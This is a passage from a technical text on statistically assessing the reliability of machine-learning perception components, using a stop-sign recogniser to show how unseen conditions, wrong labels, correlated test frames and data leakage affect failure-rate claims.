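Duplicate records are more dangerous because they make the estimate too low. If the developer accidentally stores every encounter twice, no class appears only once and the estimated unseen share is zero. Overlapping recordings can have a similar effect. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) uses the highD traffic dataset and treats each of more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as the car under study, so one unusual event can appear in the records of several neighbouring vehicles.

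It is hard to tell from the 40 classes seen once how quickly more recording would reduce the missing 0.4%. That share could consist of about 40 conditions that each occur once in 10,000 encounters, and another 10,000 records would then reduce it to about 0.15%. It could also consist of about 4,000 conditions that each occur once in a million encounters. Another 10,000 records would then reveal about 40 of them and reduce the unseen share only to 0.396%. Both situations would typically produce about 40 classes seen once. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that, with many rare triggers like those in the second case, finding enough of the unknown hazards may be economically infeasible.

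A developer may instead want to be sure of having recorded every condition above a chosen frequency. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats this like a collector's attempt to complete a set of coupons. About 60,000 random records give a 95% chance of including the glare that occurs once in 20,000 encounters. The developer may need up to 258,000 records for the same chance of including every condition at least as common as glare.

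If engineers have listed 100 conditions that do not appear in a log of 10,000 records, each has a share of at most ln(100/0.0001)/10,000, or about 0.14%, at 99.99% confidence for all 100 at once. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) proves that no generally valid method can give a limit of a smaller order. Leaving one of these conditions untested therefore adds at most about 0.14% to the failure rate, but leaving out several could add up to the whole target rate.

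### Testing the neighbourhood of known inputs

Another approach is to test many small variations of each known input and weight the results by how often such inputs occur. Zhao and colleagues describe this method in their 2021 paper on deep learning classifiers, using the points on a square whose training and test errors appeared earlier. The classifier must assign each point to the right one of two categories. The method has four steps:

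1. Find the smallest distance between two recorded points with different correct answers, here 0.004013, and divide the square into cells slightly smaller than this. With sides of 0.004, there are 62,500 cells. The method assumes that all points in a cell have the same correct answer.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall into each cell by smoothing the distribution of the recorded points.
3. Draw random points within each cell and count how many the model gets wrong.
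4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its frequency in use, and add up the results.

The final step is to compute the weighted sum that defines the pfd, using the cells as its classes. The result is called the probability of misclassification per input because every wrong answer in these examples counts as a failure.

| Data | Ordinary test error | Average over cells | Weighted by frequency | 97.5% upper limit |
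|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse synthetic points | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Dense synthetic points | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 | 0.0053 |
| MNIST digits | 0.0235 | 0.1066 | 0.0365 | None |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.0853 | 0.2381 | 0.2344 | None |

For the points on a square, the weighted result is higher than the plain average because the model makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two categories, where inputs are also common. Zhao and colleagues consider the combined figure more trustworthy than the usual test error because it is based on more tests and accounts for the operational profile.

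The upper limits for the synthetic points look far too low, though. If the test points are a random sample from the same source, their error rate directly estimates the quantity in the last two columns. For the sparse points, that rate is almost ten times the calculated limit. The smoothing may be one cause. For the points on a square, its width is 0.2, fifty times the width of a cell, so it can blur the places where inputs are concentrated.

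Another likely cause is how the method treats cells with no recorded points, where it is weakest. It takes the model's most common answer in such a cell as correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell gets a perfect score there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong where the model performs very badly, and suggest that people might have to label those regions.

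Images cause a further problem because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For the two image collections, Zhao and colleagues used a neural network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, then examined only the most frequent cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the reported speeds, a computer working through one cell at a time would take about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. They suggest examining enough cells to account for, say, 99% of operation and assuming that every input in the rest fails. For the stop-sign recogniser, that remaining 1% would add 0.01 to the pfd, five times the target.

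Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the method by examining a random sample of regions around recorded images. In one case study, a simulated underwater vehicle has to recognise pipes, tanks and other objects. Each image consists of 196,608 numbers, which they compress to eight to estimate its frequency. The estimates stabilise as they sample more regions. But every region surrounds an image already collected, so a condition missing from the collection has no weight in the result.

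The second case study is a small ground vehicle that recognises five kinds of traffic sign, including stop signs. Dong and colleagues trained one model normally and another on deliberately altered images, which usually makes a model less sensitive to small changes. Average precision on the signs fell from 0.98 with normal training to almost 0.81 with altered images. They warn that such training can make a model less reliable overall if it loses too much accuracy on ordinary images.

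### Choosing tests that are likely to fail

Sahu and Carlan propose filling gaps in a test set with a method borrowed from conventional software testing. The developer chooses a type of defect, such as poor performance in weather missing from the test set, and a data-quality measure that can reveal it. If the test set falls short on that measure, the developer adds suitable images and checks whether the model's performance drops, which would show that the new images have exposed a weakness. The developer then repeats the process with another type of defect.

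They tried this on a stop-sign recogniser, using a German collection of traffic-sign images. The recogniser originally missed 3.33% of the signs, 17 times the running target. With artificial snow added, it missed 32.6%. It missed 98.33% of images altered to produce patterns of neuron activity that the original test set lacked. When a monitor rejected images with unfamiliar patterns, the recogniser missed 7.9% of the remaining snowy images.

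These tests are designed to find faults, and only some of their results can be used in a failure rate. The 32.6% is a miss rate for a whole class of images. If the artificial snow were realistic and snow affected 1% of encounters, snow would add 0.0033 to the pfd, which is more than the target allows in total. But if the developer keeps only the snowy images that the recogniser finds difficult, as the performance check encourages, the miss rate no longer applies to snow in general. The images with unusual neuron patterns are even harder to use, because nobody has shown that a camera would record anything like them.

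Collecting extra images of a rare condition can support a failure-rate claim if the developer chooses them at random within that condition and weights the results by how often the condition occurs in use. Suppose snow partly hides the sign in one encounter in 1,000. If the recogniser finds the sign in all of 42 random such images, its miss rate in snow is below 0.2 at 99.99% confidence, so snow contributes less than 0.0002 to the pfd. Ordinary random sampling would need about 42,000 encounters to collect as many snow images. If the recogniser missed the sign in half of the 42 images, the upper limit on snow's contribution would be about 0.0008.

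The Good–Turing estimate can help decide where to look when nobody knows which conditions are missing. Bubeck and colleagues developed a method for finding dangerous faults in an electricity network by drawing candidate faults from several sources. At each step, the method estimates the share of undiscovered faults in each source, adds an allowance for uncertainty, and takes the next candidate from the source with the highest total. A developer with cameras in a city, a mountain region and a port could use it to choose where to record next.

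### Simulated and altered images

Simulators and image editing can supply conditions that are too rare or dangerous to photograph. Sahu and Carlan edited existing images because collecting new ones was too laborious for their study, and they leave open whether such images can replace real ones in a test. For a failure-rate claim, it isn't enough that the images look realistic to people. The developer must limit how much more often the recogniser fails on real images than on artificial ones in the same condition. If the difference is at most d and the miss rate on artificial images is q, a condition with share p in use adds at most this much to the pfd:

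p × (q + d)

To estimate d, the developer can photograph real signs in the condition, recreate each scene in the simulator, and count the pairs in which the recogniser misses the real sign but finds the simulated one. The true share of such pairs is an upper limit on d. If 1,000 random pairs include none, d is below 0.0092 at 99.99% confidence. In a condition that makes up 1% of encounters, this adds 0.00009 to the failure-rate limit. If simulated images are used for all driving conditions, it adds 0.0092, more than four times the target.

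Reducing d to 0.001 would take about 9,200 pairs without such a miss. But 9,200 real photographs without a miss would support a pfd of 0.001 by themselves, so simulation saves little real data if the developer has to repeat the comparison in every condition. The large saving comes from assuming that the gap is no bigger in conditions nobody has photographed than in those where it was measured.

Developers can test this assumption by holding back some conditions. They might measure the gap in rain, fog and darkness, use it to predict the recogniser's miss rate in real snow, and check that prediction against photographs. A successful check in snow is weaker evidence about glare, which affects a camera differently. Dong and colleagues trained and tested their underwater recogniser in simulated pools and expect the experiments to be reproducible in real tanks. Without a comparison with real tanks,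 a failure rate from those tests applies only to the simulation.

Editing a real photograph leaves the street, the sign and the camera unchanged, so any new miss comes from the edit. But artificial snow may leave out other effects of a snowfall, such as dimmer light or snow on the lens. Edits can also be more severe than the conditions in real use. In Sahu and Carlan's railway example, random pixel noise reduced the average overlap from 57.9% to less than 5%. This reveals a weakness in the model, but it cannot contribute to a failure rate until someone finds out how often a working camera produces that much noise.

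## What do wrong labels and incomplete failure records do to the claim?

For every miss rate so far, we have assumed that the images were correctly labeled as containing a stop sign or not. If some labels are wrong, the developer can still make a valid claim by adding the rate of wrong labels to the measured miss rate, as Kläs and colleagues show.

### Adding the label-fault rate

Suppose the recogniser truly fails on an image. The test either counts this failure or overlooks it, and it can overlook it only if the label is wrong. Overlooked failures therefore cannot be more common than wrong labels, which gives a simple bound:

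true failure probability ≤ failure rate on the labelled data + label-fault rate

In a real test, the assessor uses the upper confidence limit for the first term. The bound assumes the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a real failure and every counted failure is real.

If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, they use up half of the stop-sign target of 0.002. The test must then show that the failure rate on the labelled data is below 0.001, so the number of misses allowed in 100,000 images falls from 148 to 63. A recogniser would need a measured miss rate of about 0.0005, a quarter of the target, to have a 97% chance of passing.

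| Label-fault rate | Left for measured failures | Images needed if there are no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 | 4,601 |
| 0.05% | 0.0015 | 6,136 |
| 0.10% | 0.0010 | 9,206 |
| 0.15% | 0.0005 | 18,417 |
| 0.19% | 0.0001 | 92,099 |
| 0.20% or more | Nothing | No number is enough |

The last row applies to a test of any size, because adding images does not lower the share of wrong labels. If 0.3% of labels are wrong, a recogniser could miss three signs in 1,000 without the test counting any misses.

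Wrong labels can create false misses as well as hide real ones. If an image labelled "stop sign" contains no stop sign, the test records a miss when a recogniser correctly reports nothing. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) warns that poor labels can make a network look either better or worse than it is.

The dangerous label fault is a stop sign that annotators overlooked, because the test leaves out images labelled as having no sign. The label-fault rate in the bound must therefore be the share of real stop signs that annotators overlooked. Rechecking the 100,000 test images cannot reveal any of these signs, so someone has to search the images that were left out.

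### How often are labels wrong?

In the best-known audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten standard datasets using confident learning, which flags labels that disagree with a model's predictions. They had five crowd workers review each flagged item selected for checking, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The lowest rate was 0.15%, for the handwritten digits in MNIST, and even that is three quarters of the stop-sign target.

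In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the flagged images with label errors made up about 6% of the whole set. Experts then checked a sample of the unflagged images and found problems with 16% of their labels, which raised the estimate for the whole set to about 20%. More than half of the problems in the unflagged images were photographs that fitted two labels, so the estimate depends partly on what counts as an error.

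Driving data have similar problems, even when companies pay professionals to label them. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) shows a scene from a public dataset in which the annotators missed several cars and a truck less than 25 metres from the recording vehicle. Kang and colleagues' organisation employs expert auditors but found it too expensive to check every item.

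In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, a widely used collection of German street scenes. The images originally had 896 pedestrian labels. The researchers found 97 pedestrians with no label and 109 with a badly placed box, counting only clearly recognisable people at least 25 pixels tall, outside the regions that KITTI's annotators had deliberately left unlabelled.

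In September 2026, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues published a larger study, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. They relabelled four datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object. The table gives errors as a percentage of the original number of labels. An object is "clear" if it is at least 40 pixels tall and the combined judgements give one class a probability of at least 80%.

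| Dataset | Missing, all objects | Missing, clear objects | Wrong class, clear objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 8.4% | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 57.4% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 44.1% | 7.3% | 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Most of the missing objects are small, partly hidden or crowded together, and the high figure for KITTI includes regions left unlabelled on purpose. The developer of a stop-sign recogniser can reasonably ignore a sign 200 metres away that will appear again at closer range. But even the lowest rate of missing labels for clear objects, 2.4%, is 12 times the stop-sign target. Annotators may overlook fewer stop signs because the signs are built to be conspicuous, but none of these figures measures whether they do.

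Experts who checked the new labels estimated that 3.8% to 11.6% of visible objects were still unlabeled, depending on the dataset.

Better labels can raise or lower a test result. With the new labels, the average precision of YOLOv8-L, a common object detector, fell from 74.7 to 26.7 on KITTI and rose from 38.1 to 44.4 on Cityscapes. Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it places the boxes.

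### Finding faults and counting those that remain

Software can flag suspicious labels for people to review. Jöckel and colleagues use confident learning to do this for images of traffic signs. They treat this search as separate from estimating how many weak points remain in the data, and only that estimate belongs in a failure-rate calculation.

The distinction matters because the tools miss many errors. In the KITTI pedestrian study, Penquitt and colleagues found that even the best tools missed up to 66% of them. If annotators had overlooked 0.3% of stop signs and a tool missed two thirds of those, 0.2% of stop signs would remain unlabeled, which equals the entire target. Hasty corrections can also make labels worse. The cheapest way of checking proposed pedestrians, asking 11 people a single question, introduced more errors than it removed.

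The number of errors a tool finds is also a poor estimate of the total. The 6% error estimate for ImageNet came from flagged images and missed most of the problems. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends checking a random sample to estimate the error rate.

### Hard images and shared mistakes

The worst-case bound would be far too pessimistic if wrong labels were spread randomly across images. Suppose annotators overlook one sign in 1,000 and the recogniser also misses one in 1,000. If these mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same sign only once in a million encounters. If the recogniser misses every sign the annotators overlooked, both miss the same sign once in 1,000 encounters.

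The true figure probably lies between these extremes, but we can't assume it is near the lower one, because images that are hard to label are often hard for the model too. In the relabelling studies, the objects people overlooked were mostly small or partly hidden, which typically makes them hard for detectors as well.

Models can also learn the annotators' mistakes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes a two-year check of all 400,000 labels in a collection of scanned documents. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, yet the best published model disagrees with only 1.2% of the labels in the test set, so it must reproduce most of the wrong ones. For example, placeholder pages for unavailable images usually had the label "advertisement". All 45 classifiers trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set, including the 11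 that had other labels.

Larger models may be more prone to this. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on the ImageNet photographs whose labels they could correct. The model that ranked first on the original labels ranked 29th on the corrected ones, and the model that had ranked last moved to first.

Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating the label-fault rate from agreement between annotators, which works only if the annotators make different mistakes. If two annotators each overlook 1% of signs independently, they disagree about roughly 2% of the signs and both overlook one in 10,000. If they both overlook the same 1%, such as faded signs, they never disagree, and 1% of the signs stay unlabeled. Klie and colleagues also warn that annotators can agree on a wrong label.

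Showing annotators an existing label makes their answers even less independent. Penquitt and colleagues compared answers given with and without a suggested class. For kitchen objects in COCO, the suggestion raised the average share of votes for that class by 16.8 percentage points. They saw no such effect for KITTI, so the problem depends on how ambiguous the objects are.

### When the worst case is too harsh

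If the annotators' error rates are known, the developer can correct the measured failure rate instead of adding every fault to it. Suppose reviewers watch recordings and report each sign that the recogniser missed. Let a be the probability that they report a miss when there was none, and let δ be the amount by which that probability rises when there was one. The corrected rate is:

(reported rate − a) / δ

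*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) applies the same formula to individual labels to check whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Suppose the reviewers spot 90% of real misses and wrongly report a miss in 0.02% of the other encounters. If they report misses in 0.11% of encounters, the corrected rate is (0.11% − 0.02%) / 0.8998, or 0.10%. Their reports are wrong in about 0.03% of encounters, so the worst-case bound would be 0.11% + 0.03%, or 0.14%.

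The correction depends on how often the reviewers spot the signs that the recogniser misses. If they spot only 40% of these, the same reports imply a miss rate of 0.0023, which is above the target. Measuring the reviewers' detection rate on ordinary signs would not reveal this weakness. Estimating their error rates also adds uncertainty. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* gives a bound on the total error, but the bound contains unknown quantities, so it does not by itself provide a confidence interval.

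The alternative is to relabel a random subsample very carefully and calculate an upper limit for the fault rate. Klie and colleagues recommend the exact binomial method or its counterpart for sampling from a finite population. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) makes a similar adjustment for the size of the dataset. The adjusted limit is slightly tighter, but it applies only to that dataset and not to the next batch from the same annotators.

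Small subsamples are of little use for estimating label error rates. With 100 checked items and a true error rate of 5%, the margin is about four percentage points either way at 95% confidence. To show with 99.99% confidence that annotators overlooked less than 0.1% of stop signs, reviewers would have to find 9,206 signs in the raw recordings and confirm that every one already had a label. If one image in 100 contains a stop sign, they would have to search about 920,000 images. If they instead found ten overlooked signs among 10,000, the estimate would be 0.1%, but the upper limit at the same confidence would be 0.28%, which is above the 0.1% target.

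The risks of error in the audit and the test also add up, so two limits at 99.99% confidence support a combined claim at only 99.98% confidence.

After such an audit, the 9,206 signs are themselves a carefully labelled test set, and they support the target with up to four misses. An audit this strict therefore saves little work for a single test. It is more useful if the same annotators label many test sets under the same instructions, because the measured fault rate can then apply to all of them.

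Acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing, tests only whether a batch is good enough, which can cut the number of checks by up to half. In the stricter of two plans by Klie and colleagues, an inspector checks 428 items from a batch of 1,000 and accepts the batch if no more than eight are wrong. But this plan is meant to accept batches with an error rate of 1%, five times the stop-sign target.

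Even a large random sample can underestimate the label error rate. An earlier sample of 16,000 documents from the scanned collection gave an error rate of 8.1%, not counting documents that fit several categories, whereas the full check found 9.0% in the same part of the collection. Larson and Leach suggest that reviewers notice some errors only after seeing many similar documents.

### Logs that do not separate false alarms from misses

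A failure record can be correct but omit the type of each failure. Suppose a log shows 1,000 failures in ten million images, of which 100,000 contain a stop sign. The failure rate per image is 0.0001, which looks 20 times better than the target. But if all 1,000 failures were missed signs, the pfd would be 0.01, five times worse than the target. The assessor can safely treat every failure as a miss, but must then divide by the number of signs, not images.

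In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad studied a claim about a safety monitor in an automated vehicle. The monitor either allows a planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by not intervening when it should (a miss). The claim is about the total probability of failure per decision, counting both types together, so the type of failure might seem irrelevant.

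They use CBI, which reports the lowest confidence compatible with the assessor's few prior beliefs. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident before operation that the total failure probability is no higher than 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and wants 95% confidence in a slightly weaker claim. The assessor also believes that no real classifier is perfect, and can express this as a minimum for the total failure probability or as separate minimums for false alarms and misses, here 10⁻¹⁵ each.

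Four theorems give the lowest justified confidence for each combination of log and belief. If there are no failures, all four give the same result, so the missing detail doesn't affect the confidence. This is because the probability of seeing only successes depends on the total failure probability, regardless of how it is split between the two types of failure.

A single failure after about 9 × 10¹¹ successes lowers the assessor's confidence below 95%. The table shows roughly how many further successes the assessor needs to get back to 95%.

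| | Minimum for the total only | Minimum for each type |
|---|---|---|
| Log counts failures without their type | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| Log separates false alarms and misses | Confidence cannot be regained | 10¹³ |

With the less detailed log, one failure is weak evidence against the monitor because the claimed limit here is only about 1% above the engineering target. A monitor that just meets the target would fail almost as often as one that just exceeds the limit.

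Suppose the detailed log shows that the failure was a false alarm. If the assessor has set a minimum only for the total, a good monitor's rare failures might all be misses. A false alarm would then be impossible for a good monitor, and no number of later successes could restore confidence. With a minimum of 10⁻¹⁵ for each type, the false alarm is possible but could be about 110,000 times more likely for a bad monitor than for a good one. The assessor would then need a thousand times as many successes to restore confidence as with the less detailed log.

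Better records can make the claim harder to support. For any fixed set of prior beliefs, the confidence from the less detailed log is a weighted average of the confidences for each possible mix of failure types, so the confidence for a particular mix can be very low even when the average is not. CBI is conservative only with respect to the evidence it uses, and here that evidence did not include the type of failure.

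Salako and Muhammad offer a safe way to use such a log, which is to calculate the confidence for every possible split of the failures into false alarms and misses and report the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. After any failure, this method gives zero confidence unless the assessor can justify a minimum for each type, and it is hard to imagine evidence for a minimum such as 10⁻¹⁵. The exact figure has a fairly small effect, though. Raising both minimums a thousandfold would reduce the 10¹³ further successes needed by only about 60%.

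The targets in this example are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad did not derive them from an automotive safety level or from the rate of dangerous events for a whole vehicle. At ten decisions a second, one vehicle would need more than 30,000 years to make 10¹³ decisions. The warning about discarding the type of failure also applies to the stop-sign target, but these numbers do not, because that target is millions of times less strict.

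Their analysis also assumes that every decision is labeled correctly, and they state that they do not model label uncertainty. Labels would be especially doubtful when the monitor intervenes, because nobody sees what would have happened without the intervention and analysts have to reconstruct it with a simulation. For a claim near 10⁻¹⁰, the bound of Kläs and colleagues would allow fewer than about one wrong label in nine billion decisions.

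## What if the tests are correlated, or the test set has been used before?

Even with perfect labels, a set of test images may contain much less information than the same number of independent images. The stop-sign example allows 148 misses in 100,000 images, assuming each image is a separate random draw. Suppose instead that the images are video frames, 100 from each of 1,000 drives. On average, four drives in 1,000 go badly, perhaps because of dirt on the lens. The recogniser misses half the frames in those drives and none in the others, so its pfd is exactly 0.002.

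Such a recogniser would pass about 7 tests in 100,000 if the images were independent, but it passes about a third of tests with these drives, because a test set often happens to contain only one or two bad drives, or none.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians describe this loss of information with a design effect, which reduces the number of tests to an effective number:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

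Here m is the number of frames from each drive, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames from the same drive. When misses are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that the recogniser misses a second frame from a drive, given that it missed the first. The denominator is the factor by which correlation increases the variance of the measured miss rate. Each frame contributes its own variance, plus ρ times that variance for each of the m − 1 other frames from its drive.

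In the example, ρ is about 0.5, so the 100,000 frames are equivalent to 100,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 1,980 independent tests. If the recogniser misses no frames, the upper limit on its pfd is 0.0046 at 99.99% confidence, more than twice the target. Missing 148 frames is equivalent to about three misses in 1,980 independent tests, and the limit is then 0.008.

Taking more frames from the same drives hardly helps:

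| Frames from each of 1,000 drives | Total frames | Effective tests if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,818 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,980 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,998 |

The developer needs more drives. At 100 frames each, supporting the target takes 2,324 drives without a miss. If the developer also weights the images to match the operational profile, the effective sample size falls further.

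Correlation between samples is a particular problem for stop signs. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), a study of public driving datasets, notes that neighbouring samples overlap most near intersections, where the vehicle stands still or moves slowly.

### Estimating the correlation

The value of 0.5 is only an assumption, and a clean test gives no information about ρ because there are no misses to compare. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that the developer must measure the correlation between pass/fail results, which can differ from the correlation between the model's scores. For a question-answering model, the estimated correlation between scores for questions about the same paragraph was −0.003, but it was 0.064 when Noonan recorded only whether each score was in the top tenth.

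A dataset therefore has no single effective size. In another of Noonan's examples, 1,000 rows of text were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for a cutoff at the median and 621 for a cutoff at the 95th percentile. Similarly, a value of ρ measured on false alarms may be wrong for missed signs.

Drives also differ in length. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the average cluster size as a reasonable substitute for m, but Noonan shows that using the average understates the variance when ρ is positive. The right value is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of frames. If half of the drives have 20 frames and half have 180, the average is 100 and the right value is 164. Using 164 instead of 100 lowers the effective number of tests from 1,980 to about 1,210.

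*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is only a rough method. It recommends a beta-binomial model, which draws a separate failure rate for each cluster from a beta distribution. For 1,000 clean drives with ρ = 0.5, that model gives an upper limit of 0.0018, which meets the target, while the rough method gives 0.0046.

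The difference comes from the assumed shape of the distribution. The beta distribution implies many drives with only a few misses each, and a clean test is strong evidence against that pattern. If the misses instead occur in a few very bad drives, as in the dirty-lens example, the limit is about 0.0046. A developer who wants to use the lower figure needs evidence about how misses are spread across drives.

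Counting a whole drive as failed if it contains any miss also avoids having to estimate ρ. If 1,000 test drives contain no misses, then with 99.99% confidence, fewer than 0.92% of all drives have a miss. When all drives have the same number of frames, the share of missed frames cannot exceed the share of drives with a miss, so it is also below 0.92%. This limit is 4.6 times the target, but it holds for any correlation within drives.

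### Frame, sign, encounter or drive

A failure-rate claim should use a unit that matches the safety function. Salako and Zhao define an execution as any set of actions that makes sense as one unit of operation, such as the response to one demand, the response to a sequence of inputs, or a mile of driving. A vehicle has to stop once each time it approaches a stop sign, so the natural unit for the recogniser is an encounter, or one approach to one sign. The developer then has to define failure for the whole approach, for example as the component not confirming the sign in time to brake.

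Suppose each of the 1,000 drives includes five encounters. If the component handles all 5,000 encounters correctly and they are independent, its pfd per encounter is below 0.0018, which meets the target. But the encounters in one drive share the same camera and weather. Even a correlation of 0.1 between them reduces the 5,000 encounters to about 3,570 effective tests and raises that limit to 0.0026.

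It also helps to count distinct signs, because a fleet that uses the same roads every day might collect 5,000 encounters with only 200 signs. A faded sign among them would cause trouble repeatedly. Such a test could be adequate for a shuttle that will always follow that route, but for public streets all over Germany it is a sample of only 200 signs, probably all from one town.

Drives are the safest unit of the four, but they can also be correlated, for example if they all took place in the same snowy week. The developer should therefore spread drives over vehicles, places and seasons, and group any that share an important condition.

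### Why a long clean run can lower confidence

Assessors often suspect that tests are correlated but have no value for ρ. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include this suspicion in conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). They use a model by Klotz with two unknowns, the pfd x and the chance λ that a failure follows a failure. The tests are independent if λ = x. If λ is larger, failures and successes tend to come in streaks. The probability of n successes in a row is:

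(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ = 1, every result repeats the first, so this probability is 1 − x however long the test. A system with a pfd just above 0.0001 would then pass a test of any length about 99.99% of the time.

The assessor states a degree of belief φ that the results come in streaks. In their companion paper, Salako and Zhao need no full prior distribution, only the confidence θ that the pfd meets an engineering goal ε. Leaving out negative correlation, which has almost no effect on clean tests, the lowest justified confidence that the pfd is below b is:

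θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ + φ(1 − b)]

This is the earlier CBI formula with an added term, φ(1 − b), for a system that just exceeds the limit but succeeds in an unbroken streak. Additional clean tests shrink every other term but leave this one unchanged.

The effect on the stop-sign claim is large. Take the earlier assessor, who starts with 90% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.0005.

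| Images without a miss | Confidence if tests are independent | Confidence with a 1% suspicion of streaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,650 | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| 4,670 | 99.99% | 89.7% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 38% |
| 20,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.4% |

A recogniser with a pfd of 0.0005 should miss about five signs in 10,000. The longer it goes without missing any, the more likely it is that the test results are correlated rather than independent.

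Salako and Zhao give an example with 100,000 tests without a failure and an engineering goal of 0.00001. If the tests are independent, the upper limit on the probability of failure on demand is 0.000047 at 99% confidence. If there is even a 0.35% prior probability that the tests are positively correlated, the limit rises to 0.1, more than 2,000 times as high.

Confidence can fall even without the assumption that a good system only just meets its goal. In Salako and Zhao's first paper, three assessors have complete prior distributions with the same average pfd of 0.0001, and each thinks there is a 5% chance of positive correlation. The confidence of all three rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. It takes longest to fall for the assessor who started with 83% confidence in the limit, while the others started with 60% and 63%.

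If the system might contain no faults, confidence levels off rather than collapsing. With 70% confidence that the system has none and a 1% suspicion that test results come in streaks, confidence levels off at about 98.6%. This may help a simple reactor protection system, but it is unlikely to help a learned recogniser.

A few misses can help the assessor, because a test with both successes and failures rules out an unbroken streak. Confidence can then approach certainty, but only after many more successes. Misses do not help if the assessor's initial belief in streaks is too strong. If the misses are isolated and φ is at least as large as θ, the justified confidence is zero regardless of later results.

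The Klotz model is crude because it links each test only to the one before, with a constant correlation. An unbroken streak across thousands of separate drives is hard to believe if the developer chose the drives at random. But random selection does not stop annotators from overlooking the same faint signs in every drive, so the assessor still needs a reason to set φ close to zero.

### Test scenes that resemble the training data

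Test results can also depend on the data used to develop the model. This is called data leakage, and it can happen by accident. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) quotes a practitioner who pooled the images from several vehicles and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to validation. Consecutive video frames then often end up in different sets, so the model is tested on scenes nearly identical to those it was trained on.

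Some public datasets even contain exact copies. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) found that 93% of the test images in a collection of aerial photographs were also in the training set. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar fingerprints, can find many such copies. Hashing is less likely to match two photographs of a crossroads taken from opposite directions, so developers also need to compare where the images were taken.

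Splitting the data by drive keeps neighbouring frames from ending up in both the training and test sets, but different drives may pass the same place. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* reports that about 85% of the test samples in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, lie within five metres of a training sample, as do 42% of those in Argoverse 2. When the data were split by location instead, some systems that draw road maps from camera images lost more than 45 points of average precision on a 100-point scale.

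In *Don't Test Where You Trained* (November 2026), Poh, Rösch and Stiller measured the effect of testing near training locations for systems that plan a car's path directly from sensor data. In the standard benchmark, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They trained each system twice, once on the original training set and once on a set from separate areas, then compared both versions on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set.

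The original versions of three systems scored 3.4 to 6.1 points higher than the other versions on a 100-point scale. A baseline without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, gained only 1.5 points. For the system with the largest gap, the advantage was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed and 0.7 elsewhere. The result closest to a failure rate is the share of scenes in which that system scored zero, for instance because its path left the road. This share was 5.4% for the original version and 10.6% for the other.

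In contrast to Poh and colleagues, Löwens and colleagues found no drop in one system's performance when they removed Pittsburgh from the training data. Their benchmark partly uses artificially re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other systems on recorded scenes, both systems lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. Their paper leaves open whether memory of a place also helps on re-rendered scenes.

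Testing on familiar streets can be valid, since a robotaxi may only ever drive on streets that appear in its training data. But the measured miss rate will be misleading if familiar places make up a different share of the test than of use. Suppose the recogniser misses 0.001 of signs in familiar places and 0.004 elsewhere. A test set with 90% familiar places gives a miss rate of 0.0013, but if only 10% of the places in use are familiar, the pfd is 0.0037. The developer can correct for this by treating familiarity as another class in the weighted sum, provided the test includes enough unfamiliar places.

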